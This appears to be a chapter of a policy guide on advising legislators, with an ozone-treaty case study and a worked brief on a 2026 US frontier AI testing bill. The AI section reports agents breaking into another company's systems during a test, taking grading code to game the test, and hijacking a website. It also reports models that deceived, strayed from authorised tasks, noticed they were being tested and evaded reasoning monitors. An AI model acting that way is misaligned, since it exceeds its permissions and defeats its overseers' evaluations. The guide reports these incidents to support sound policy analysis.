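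The minimum wage example suggests that the two sides were partly asking different questions, and an adviser can answer both. A brief on testing frontier models should cover what the tests would catch and what they would cost a small company. Before writing it, the adviser can ask aides from each party which result would change their member's mind, and then send everyone the same brief. An adviser can't give a three-month-old preprint the standing of an established paper or repair a party's trust in scientists. A shared reading list wouldn't produce agreement either, since two members can cite one paper for opposite purposes.

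It helps to cite sources that both parties already use, provided the sources support the same finding. Parties can use the same evidence even when their goals differ. Furnas notes in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that the parties want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists. Writing a separate version of the advice for each party would be a mistake, because aides compare what they receive.

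### Choosing a format

| Format | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone answer within a day | Someone has proposed an amendment, or a member speaks tomorrow | It leaves no record unless a short email follows |
| Two-page brief | An office is learning the subject or choosing among options | It can't settle a real dispute |
| Private briefing | Members want to ask basic questions without an audience | Opponents can't hear or challenge it |
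| Public testimony | A committee needs a claim on the record | Five minutes is too short to weigh evidence |
| Written follow-up answers | A question needed a figure, or the witness made a mistake | Members' attention may have moved on |
| Help with drafting | Members have chosen a policy and need workable wording | It can slide into advocacy |

An aide who wondered in September 2025 whether the narrowed wording of California's SB 53 would cover a cyberattack that hurt nobody needed an answer by phone, because the governor signed the bill before the end of the month and a thorough memo in October would have been too late. The British Parliament's libraries provide this kind of quick help through a confidential enquiry service, according to UK Parliament's *How is research used*.

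A private briefing works best when the adviser leaves a one-page handout, as in Zelizer's experiment, and the adviser should offer the briefing to both parties. Testimony has room for perhaps 650 spoken words, enough for one finding, how sure the witness is of it, and what it means for the bill. The witness should put the rest in the written statement.

Written follow-up deserves more effort than witnesses usually give it. When a state official told a California hearing that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, legislators considering amending the law needed to know which condition the attack did not meet and what wording would have covered it. Those details are easier to explain in writing than in oral testimony.

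An adviser who helps draft legislation should check that its requirements can be measured. No current test can show that a developer has met a requirement to "prove a model safe," but a requirement to publish the results of named tests can be enforced. An adviser who starts recommending a policy has become an issue advocate and should say so. Lobbying rules may also apply, which is why Crowley and colleagues trained their researchers in them.

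### The order of a two-page brief

1. **The decision and its date**, such as "Section 4, committee vote on 12 March". An aide with fifty unread emails can tell at once whether this one matters.
2. **Who wrote it, who pays them and in what role they are writing.** One MP told Kenny and colleagues that "the first thing we look at is who is it from".
3. **The answer**, in two or three sentences, with the level of confidence. Many people will read no further.
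4. **The three or four findings behind the answer.** Each finding needs its main weakness in the same sentence, because the officials whom Spohn and colleagues studied took so little notice of methods.
5. **The options, including no new law**, with the cost of each and who would do the work. Officials care about these things, but Spohn and colleagues found that research seldom reports costs or the political context.
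6. **What specialists dispute**, how many take each side, and what evidence would change the answer. Otherwise a member may first hear of the dissenting study from an opponent.
7. **A name, a phone number and an expiry date.** A reader can then ask the next question, and nobody quotes July's test scores in December.

The references can go on a separate sheet. The findings need plain words, even where a technical term would be shorter. Most members won't understand "The model was sandbagging, so elicitation was inadequate," but they could use "The model scored lower than it could have, so this test doesn't show that it's safe" in a speech as written.

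### How delivery goes wrong

The most common failure is giving advice after the bill's text is fixed. Kenny and colleagues heard that British bill committees start taking evidence once the "battle lines" between the parties are drawn, and by then party managers have agreed on the witnesses. Advisers can tell they are too late when aides stop asking what a clause would do and ask only for a quotation to support it. California's working group on frontier AI avoided this problem by reporting while SB 53 was still open to change. An adviser who is too late can still propose one small amendment, or save the work for the law's first review.

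Legislators confused by jargon tend not to ask questions, so if nobody asks one after a briefing on evaluation awareness, the members probably didn't follow it. An adviser can catch most of these problems before the meeting by asking an aide to explain the main point back.

A witness panel with one expert from each side can hide how widely each view is held. If 90% of specialists agree, two chosen at random would disagree only 18% of the time, but a committee that invites one from each camp guarantees a disagreement. Afterwards members say that "the experts are divided". A witness can prevent this by stating early on how common their own view is, and the chair can ask each witness what most of their colleagues think. A divided panel is accurate on whether AI might escape human control, because specialists are split on that question, but it would give a false impression of controversy about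 whether people can get past chatbots' safeguards.

Witnesses also get questions outside their field. Someone who tests models may be asked about jobs or China, and the answer will carry the same authority in the transcript as one about testing. Slides from POST, the British Parliament's science office, list relying on individual experts rather than bodies of evidence among the habits that shape how Parliament uses research. An answer that mentions no study is a warning sign. It's better to say "I don't know, but I'll send you the name of someone who does", and to send it the same day.

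The last failure is hardest for prominent people to avoid, because listeners attach a panel's name to whatever its members say. Yoshua Bengio ran this risk at the Security Council, where he called for licensing while he was co-chair of the UN panel. The mistake becomes visible when a legislator says, or a headline reads, "the UN panel wants licensing". A witness who serves on a panel can begin each sentence with "the panel found" or "my own guess is". If a legislator still confuses the two, the witness can write to the committee that week and ask it to print the correction.

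## Revising the advice as evidence changes: the ozone layer

Correcting a whole assessment is harder than correcting one misreported answer, which a witness can do with a letter, because governments may already have acted on the assessment. Scientists advising governments on the ozone layer raised their forecast of the damage, lowered it twice, and then found that they had left out the process that mattered most. Governments kept asking for their advice and have used it to tighten the ozone treaty many times.

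### A forecast that kept moving

Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 20 to 30 kilometres up. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and cleaning solvents. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything, and were making close to a million tons a year. But this also means that nothing destroys CFCs near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

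Each chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through a two-step cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

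Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, so advisers depended on calculations, which the US National Academy of Sciences redid every few years.

| Forecast | Expected loss of ozone from CFCs |
|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina, mid-1970s | 7–13% over a century |
| Academy, 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1983 | 2–4% |

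The first row comes from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), and the 1979 figure comes from Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980). The last two rows come from Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, which puts the 1979 forecast at 11–16%.

Most of the swings came from chemists repeatedly remeasuring reaction rates in the laboratory. Early in 1976 Rowland's own group found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that locks up chlorine, might last longer than they had assumed. This finding weakened his warning, and the academy delayed its report for several months to take account of it.

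The changes mattered to anyone weighing a ban. In 1982 the academy expected each 1% of ozone lost to cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, lowering the forecast ozone loss from 16.5% to 3% cut the expected number of additional cancers by more than four-fifths.

The academy's committee also worded its 1976 advice badly. In one recommendation it called for regulating some uses of CFCs within two years, unless better calculations made the danger look small. In another it advised against any decision to regulate "at this time". The next day the *New York Times* reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while another newspaper reported that they opposed a ban.

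The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. By March 1984 forecasts of ozone loss had fallen so far that the *Christian Science Monitor* said the country had "acted more out of fear than foresight". That was a fair reading of the academy's figures, but the ban didn't need a forecast of 16.5% to justify it, because spray cans could use other propellants and the ban therefore cost little.

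### One report in place of several

In 1976 British officials wrote that the expected increase in ultraviolet light was no worse than the increase from moving from the north of England to the south. In 1979 a scientific panel advising the British government put the likely ozone loss at 5–20%, close to the American range. But in a much shorter policy section bound into the same report, officials cited gaps between models and measurements and concluded that strict regulation wasn't warranted.

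Robert Watson, a British chemist working for NASA, thought that rival national reports made this too easy. *Discerning Experts*, by Oppenheimer and colleagues, draws on interviews with Watson and many of the scientists he worked with. When Watson asked Adrian Tuck of the UK Meteorological Office to join an American assessment, Tuck refused because its conclusions might contradict his own government. They agreed that the next report had to be international. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, lent its name and NASA paid. Three-quarters of the scientists who wrote the 1981 report came from outside the United States.

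Watson and others had also done some tedious but very useful groundwork. One group published a standard table of reaction rates, with an error estimate for each. Researchers ran different ozone instruments side by side to find out whether differences in readings came from the ozone or the equipment. Modelling teams agreed to test the same scenarios. After that, people could usually work out why two forecasts disagreed.

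The next assessment involved more than 150 scientists from 11 countries and filled three volumes, which readers called the Blue Books after their covers. The scientists reported that every model, in every scenario, predicted an ozone loss of roughly 40% or more at a height of 40 kilometres if emissions of the two main CFCs continued at their 1980 rate. This was accurate but could mislead a hurried reader, because most ozone lies well below that height and the total loss would be much smaller. The Blue Books had no executive summary, which Watson later called "a monstrous mistake".

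In March 1985, while the scientists were still writing, governments adopted the Vienna Convention. They promised to cooperate on ozone research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. They could add limits later, in a separate protocol.

### The hole that no model predicted

Two months later, British scientists working in Antarctica announced that up to 60% of the ozone above them was disappearing each spring. Most specialists had expected a global loss of about 5%, many decades in the future.

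The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. In 1976 the academy's experts had looked at such reactions, thinking they might wash chlorine out of the stratosphere, and judged them negligible. But icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter release chlorine from the compounds that normally bind it, and sunlight returning in spring then sets off the destruction of ozone. Antarctic explorers had recorded those clouds since Captain Scott's expedition of 1910–1912. Joseph Farman, who led the team that found the hole, knew about the clouds but wasn't a chemist, and most of the chemists had never heard of them. Rowland and Molina had each seen the reactions run very fast on the surfaces of laboratory equipment, but both discounted the result because they knew of no such surfaces in the stratosphere.

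So forecasts of ozone loss had been falling while the actual loss grew. Each revision made the models more accurate about the reactions they included but did not account for the ones they left out. The close agreement between British and American models was not reassuring, because both left out the same reactions.

The Blue Books were nearly finished when news of the ozone hole came. They noted the discovery "with great interest" in an added paragraph, which said it was too early to do more. Rather than wait for the next full assessment, Watson set up an Ozone Trends Panel in 1986 to reanalyse the measurements.

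### What governments knew when they signed

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They knew that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, and that models predicted large ozone losses in the upper stratosphere if emissions grew. They also knew that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring, and findings from a 1986 expedition had pointed to chlorine as the cause.

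The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 did not know for certain that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Two other theories, one involving air movements and the other solar activity, had not been ruled out. Results from a second expedition strongly supported the chlorine theory, but NASA did not release them until 30 September, two weeks after the signing. Nobody had convincingly shown that ozone was thinning anywhere else. Donald Heath, a NASA scientist, had twice reported a worldwide decline from satellite data, but colleagues dismissed his findings because part of the instrument was wearing out. Governments also could not be sure that industry would find good substitutes for every use of CFCs.

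Governments settled for a partial measure, under which industrial countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it within about a decade. If chlorine turned out to be harmless, they would have paid for a cut they didn't need. If it was destroying ozone, halving CFC use would be far too little. The treaty was defensible in both cases because governments had also agreed on how to change it.

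### From a finding to a tighter limit

Under the protocol, governments must review its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review they appoint panels of experts, who must report within a year. They began with four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two. Separate panels make the advice easier to revise. The science panel can change its estimate of the damage without reopening the question of which refrigerants to use, and the technology panel can report that a substitute is ready without judging how urgently it is needed.

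Governments can respond by voting to cut a listed chemical faster, and this "adjustment" binds every member without a new round of ratification. They can also add a chemical to the list, but this takes an "amendment", which each country has to ratify. Oppenheimer and colleagues count five amendments and thirteen adjustments up to 2019.

The first big tightening began with measurements of ozone above the Swiss town of Arosa. Rowland thought they showed a decline over several years, but the statisticians saw none. He asked a graduate student, Neil Harris, to find out why they didn't. Earlier analysts had pooled the stations, averaged over the year and given more weight to the steadier summer readings. The averaging hid the loss, which varied with latitude and season. Harris and Rowland found it by going through the data month by month and station by station.

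The Ozone Trends Panel included this work and reported on 15 March 1988 that ozone was declining over the populated Northern Hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. It also found that Heath had overestimated the loss and others had underestimated it. On 4 March the head of DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had said there was no evidence of a significant threat, but on 18 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs within ten years.

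In 1989 the new science panel, led by Watson and Daniel Albritton of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had to say what limits would be enough. The chemistry of the ice clouds was still too uncertain for a reliable forecast, so the panel instead calculated how much chlorine each chemical would deliver to the stratosphere, an earlier step that scientists understood much better. It concluded that the hole would persist unless emissions of long-lived chlorine and bromine compounds stopped completely. Watson was proud of that wording because it stated a consequence and left the choice to governments. Nobody was arguing for a permanent hole, though, so governments had little left to decide except how fast to act. The technology panel judged that industry could replace nearly all of the main CFCs by 2000.

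In June 1990, 27 months after the Trends Panel's announcement, governments voted in London to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. Because the main CFCs were already on the list, an adjustment was enough. They added two other chlorine compounds, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, by amendment. In 1992, after another assessment, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

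Neither DuPont's change of mind nor the panel should get all the credit. DuPont was working on substitutes it stood to sell, so the new evidence and the company's commercial interest pointed in the same direction.

Later panels had to revise advice about the remedies too. Industry replaced CFCs with other gases, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to cut back HFCs. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the last full assessment, in 2022, estimated that these cuts would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The assessors also found that companies were emitting more of some controlled gases than expected, many of them from chemicals used as raw materials, which the treaty largely exempts.

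The recovery forecast is still changing. In 2022 the science panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that raw-material emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

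### Keeping Rowland off the panels

Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, but organisers rarely invited him to join an assessment. He said they had "always eliminated" him because he had openly called for limits on CFCs. He was the best known of several outspoken scientists whom organisers left out. Watson admired Rowland and didn't expect him to distort anything, but thought that if Rowland chaired a panel, opponents would say he had made the results fit his opinions.

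Excluding Rowland from the earlier panels did some harm, but it's hard to measure how much. He habitually checked awkward results, even those that hurt his own case, as he showed with chlorine nitrate. The Trends Panel, which included him, made its most important discovery partly because he distrusted an average. With his help, earlier panels might have caught something similar, though they would probably still have missed the ice clouds, since he had missed them too.

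It's also unclear what the exclusion protected. Oppenheimer and colleagues found little evidence that the fears about him were justified, and the Trends Panel kept its authority with him as a lead author. Critics attacked the assessments anyway. The Government Accountability Project recalls that in 1995 a House subcommittee called witnesses to question the assessments. The subcommittee also heard Tom DeLay, the House majority whip, propose repealing the Environmental Protection Agency's power to carry out the treaty. One could reply that the critics would have had a stronger case against a panel led by a campaigner, and that the caution partly explains the assessments' good reputation.

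Watson was probably right to keep outspoken chemists like Rowland from chairing the assessments, but wrong to keep them off the panels. The same assessments included Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, partly so that he could explain the findings to industry. If a panel can manage the interests of someone employed by the largest CFC producer, it can manage a chemist whose opinions are on record. A rule that chairs stop campaigning during their term would have let Rowland decide for himself whether to take the job on that condition.

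### How far ozone resembles AI

People often cite the Montreal Protocol as a model for governing AI, and the two cases are alike in some ways. A few companies made most CFCs, just as a few build the frontier models. A release can be irreversible in both cases, because CFCs already in the air go on destroying ozone for decades and nobody can recall a model's weights after its developer publishes them. Advisers in both fields had to speak before the worst harm had happened.

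The comparison is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. A developer told not to release its best model has no harmless version that does the same work, because a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The model may also be most of what the company can sell. An AI panel could therefore report a danger as clearly as the Trends Panel did without a developer responding as DuPont did three days later.

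Ozone was also easier to measure than AI risk, which has no single agreed quantity. Scientists could argue about a worn instrument or a bad average, but they agreed on what they were measuring. The nearest equivalent to the chlorine calculation would be to measure an intermediate step that can be tested with some confidence, such as whether a model can break into a defended test network, instead of forecasting how much damage attackers will do. Evaluators could also copy Watson's groundwork by each testing the same model at the same time, to learn how much of the difference between two scores comes from the testers.

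Speed is a bigger problem. If AI task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, systems would handle tasks about 15 to 108 times as long after the 27 months it took to turn the 1988 finding into a new limit. Even the ozone panel's ordinary timetable would be too slow for AI. In NOAA's schedule for the 2026 assessment, journals had to accept every cited paper by 1 June, and the full report is due on 31 December. That seven-month gap matters little for gases that last for decades, but in an AI report, even the newest measurements of task length could be too low by a factor of two to three by the time the report came out.

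### Rules for revising advice on AI

An AI panel needs a faster review calendar than the ozone one. It could publish a short update on a handful of measurements every six months and a full review once a year, timed to reach committees before they draft their bills. The ozone calendar's separate dates for drafts, outside review, the last admissible paper and the summary are worth copying. Publishing the cut-off date for papers lets readers see how old the evidence is. The measurements also need funding, because a calendar can't make up for missing data. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

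Some events call for a review before the next scheduled one. The ozone treaty's members can request an extra report. They did so about emissions of one HFC, and both the science and technology panels responded, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. A legislature could let the leaders of either party on a committee demand an early review. It could also list events that start one automatically, such as a serious incident or proof that models can recognise a test the advice relied on.

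A panel should be able to start a review easily, but it should need more than one surprising result to change a finding. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the larger loss to weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track. A panel that rewrote its advice each autumn would have announced success one year and failure the next. An AI panel could ask for a second test by a different team, or a different kind of evidence, before changing a grade.

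Every change also needs a public record of the old wording, the new wording, the date and, most importantly, the reason. A legislator who saw only the academy's figures in 1984 would have concluded that the danger was shrinking. A list of reasons would have shown that the revisions mostly concerned the speed of reactions between gases, and someone might have asked what else could be happening in the stratosphere. The record should also note when a change came from members changing their minds about the same evidence, or from new members joining. An unexplained change gives opponents more material than an open revision does, although the 1984 editorial showed that they can use open revisions too.

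Last, the panel needs a way to withdraw a finding, which the early ozone assessments lacked. The 1976 judgment about particles stood until the ozone hole disproved it. The acid rain programme retracted its disputed summary only at a congressional hearing, after the director responsible had resigned. A panel can avoid such delays by deciding in advance who may propose a withdrawal, how many members must agree, and how soon they must vote. After a withdrawal, it should write to everyone who received the advice and leave the original online, marked as withdrawn.

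The notice should say whether the finding was wrong or has gone out of date. "AI agents can reliably finish programming jobs of about half an hour" was a sound statement in 2025, but newer systems have made it outdated. A high test score is wrong if the model had seen the answers in training. Legislators can fix an outdated finding by updating a number, but a wrong one casts doubt on every clause that relied on it. A bill could therefore name the findings behind its main requirements. If the panel withdraws one, the agency would have to report within 90 days on whether the requirement still makes sense without it.

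## A worked example: advice on a frontier AI testing bill

Suppose in the first week of December 2026 the staff director of a congressional committee emails two university researchers who test AI models. She asks "Is frontier AI dangerous enough to regulate?" and wants a two-page answer within ten days. The committee, dates and researchers are imaginary, but the bills and evidence are real.

### Rewriting the request

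The researchers can't answer the question as worded. "Dangerous enough" depends on how much risk a member will accept, and "regulate" could mean requiring a form or imposing a ban. So they phone the staff director and ask what the committee will vote on and when.

She tells them that the chair plans to bring up a testing bill on 10 March 2027. The present Congress will have ended by then, so sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Members disagree mainly about whether companies should keep choosing their outside testers or be required to give outside testers access. So a better question for the researchers is whether developers should have to admit outside testers before releasing a frontier model.

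It needs one more change. The most serious incident of 2026 happened during a company's own test, so a rule about release alone would not have applied to it. The researchers send back this wording, and the staff director agrees to it by email:

> "On 10 March 2027 the committee will vote on whether developers must give outside testers access to a frontier model before releasing it or using it internally. Compare leaving testing voluntary, requiring access for testers, and requiring approval. What would each cost, what does the evidence up to 4 December show, and which new facts could change the comparison before the vote?"

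Ten days is too short for the two researchers to appoint a balanced panel, but they can send their draft to a security engineer at an AI company, an official who has dealt with cyberattacks, an economist, and a colleague who thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. They can also keep a written reply to each reviewer.

### What the three proposals would do about testing

Three federal proposals were under consideration by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. They differ on who does the testing and whether a model's release has to wait for it.

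| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a government licence | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When | Continuously, with no approval step | Before release | Before release or internal use |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

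Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size. Every developer would publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire a verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

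A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. A company that denied its verifier access could owe up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a year's penalties would total $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

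Under the July text, the verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a value judgment of the kind Douglas describes, and the bill gives it to a contractor the company hires. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. Its reports could expose a problem but wouldn't fix it.

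The size thresholds are also flawed. The full July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts computing power used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, but not computing power used to answer questions. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier testing and incident reporting, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. An adviser therefore has to say which version a brief describes. Last summer the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at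 tech pace*, so its text could easily change again before March.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) announced an August letter in which five Democratic senators, including Schiff, criticized the unpredictable treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement also mentions Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review before release. Companies might well prefer a published standard to an informal one, even if the published one is stricter.

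The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. The bill would require models to meet government safety standards, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let regulators limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they released an outline in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so the researchers' findings could still influence the wording.

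Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three but object that most of it, apart from the emergency powers, would not start for 18 months. At the recent rate of progress, AI systems could by then handle tasks about 6 to 23 times as long as the systems that prompted the bill could.

People who want outside testing disagree about who should do it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours private verifiers over a bigger government testing office because "the tests don't exist yet". In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom also argues for a competitive market of verifiers. By contrast, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

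The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on another proposed framework, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement has force only if the government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has enough people and tools to keep up with every release. A law could, however, split the work by paying private groups to invent tests and having officials run them.

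### Weighing the evidence

METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. As far as METR could tell, the attackers' main aim was to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another episode on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

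The break-in shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but a single event doesn't show how often that happens. It is also awkward evidence for a testing law because it happened during a test. Requiring companies to run more tests of dangerous skills would create more chances for this kind of accident unless the law also set security rules for the tests. An outside observer on site might have noticed that agents in separate environments were talking to each other, but nobody can show that one would have.

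Legislators reacted quickly. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

A less dramatic incident is more relevant to access. In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board. Company officials had known for weeks without telling the public. The incident supports a duty to report at least as strongly as it supports testing, and reporting costs much less.

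The best evidence against a mandate also comes from OpenAI. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem, and it gave up the release without a law requiring it to, which is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

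This is a single case, however, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, makes it harder to interpret. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But the system card, the safety document published with the model, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

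The better workplace scores could mean that the model behaves better, recognises tests more often, or both. An outsider couldn't tell which by repeating the tests. A bill that only requires companies to hand over a model for testing would therefore miss much of what outsiders could contribute by reading training records and internal incident logs.

A second argument against a statute is that the White House may have made it unnecessary. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If they all do, and the auditors get proper access, a law would add less. But an administration can drop its own deadline, so neither companies nor campaigners can rely on it. The committee will know by its March vote whether the companies complied.

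| Source | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2026 | OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test | High that it happened; low on how often such things happen | Incident reports from every developer |
| Irwin, citing Reuters | OpenAI knew about a May incident for weeks before the public did | Medium | A dated account from OpenAI |
| Reuters, September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests | High for this model; low that other developers would do the same | A developer releasing a model that had failed its tests |
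| GPT-6.2 Astra system card, November 2026 | The model showed more signs of noticing tests | High that the signs increased; low on how far they distort scores | Matching results from real use |
| Hashim and colleagues | Developers have until 31 December to hire outside auditors | High that the deadline exists; low that access will be adequate | The auditors' contracts, in January |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A testing rule is only as strong as the testers' capacity | Medium | A staffing plan, or a trial with one developer |

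None of these rows compares developers that had to admit testers with developers that didn't, because no such study exists. The nearest evidence is METR's assessment at Anthropic, where outsiders found an important doubt that the company's public wording had left out. Anthropic had invited METR, so the case shows that access is useful, but not that a law has to require it.

### Putting a price on testing

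The sponsors' summaries include no estimate of the cost of testing, so the researchers make a rough one. METR's assessment at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year to study one question. If five developers each have four models a year to test, and each model raises five questions of that size (for example, hacking, biology, deception, loss of control and security), the work takes 5 × 4 × 5 × 0.5 = 50 person-years. At $400,000 a person, including overheads, that is $20 million a year.

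All of those inputs except METR's are guesses. But $4 million a year per developer is about 0.1% of the spending that puts a company in FRONTIER's top tier, and a total ten times higher would be about 1%, so wages are unlikely to be the main objection. Finding fifty qualified testers may be much harder than paying them, and some will have worked for the companies they test. Delay could matter far more than wages, because a month's wait also keeps a useful model from hospitals, researchers and people who repair software.

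### The brief

> On 10 March 2027, the committee will vote on whether developers must admit outside testers before releasing a frontier AI model or using it internally. This brief covers evidence to 4 December 2026. We are two university researchers who test AI models, and our university pays us. One of us earned $15,000 from an AI company in 2025, the other signed a letter supporting licensing, and options B and C could bring us work. We report facts and options, and don't recommend a vote. Companies' own tests catch some serious problems, but outsiders can't tell how many they miss (high confidence). We don't know whether compulsory testing would prevent a disaster (limited evidence, low agreement). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but one incident can't show how often this happens. In September, OpenAI held back a model after its own tests,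 though no law required it, and other companies might not do the same. OpenAI's next model showed more signs of noticing tests, so good scores are less reassuring, but we can't say by how much. People disagree about who should test. Private firms might invent better tests, while government testers wouldn't depend on the companies for income. We know of no survey showing what most specialists think. Option A keeps testing voluntary but makes incident reports compulsory. It costs companies little, but testers enter only by invitation. Option B gives testers compulsory access to models and records, but no power to block release. It needs roughly 50 testers and $20 million a year, and causes some delay. Option C requires approval before release. It costs the same as B, with a longer wait for every model, including useful ones. The committee could agree to reconsider A if any of the largest developers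 has no outside auditor by 1 February. Under B, it could agree to vote on C within 60 days if a developer releases a model against its testers' written advice. The committee decides how much delay to accept to avoid one serious accident, who should test, and whether to use these triggers and the 60-day limit. We'll update this brief on 1 February, and it shouldn't be used after 10 March. Any testing law needs a review one year after the first testers' reports. We can answer questions by phone.

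The paragraph headed "Your choices" keeps the researchers from making those decisions by accident. The choice of 60 days is not purely technical, because a shorter period favours people who fear the next release, while a longer one favours companies that want time to respond. The first trigger depends on a fact the committee will learn before the vote, so waiting for it won't cause a delay.

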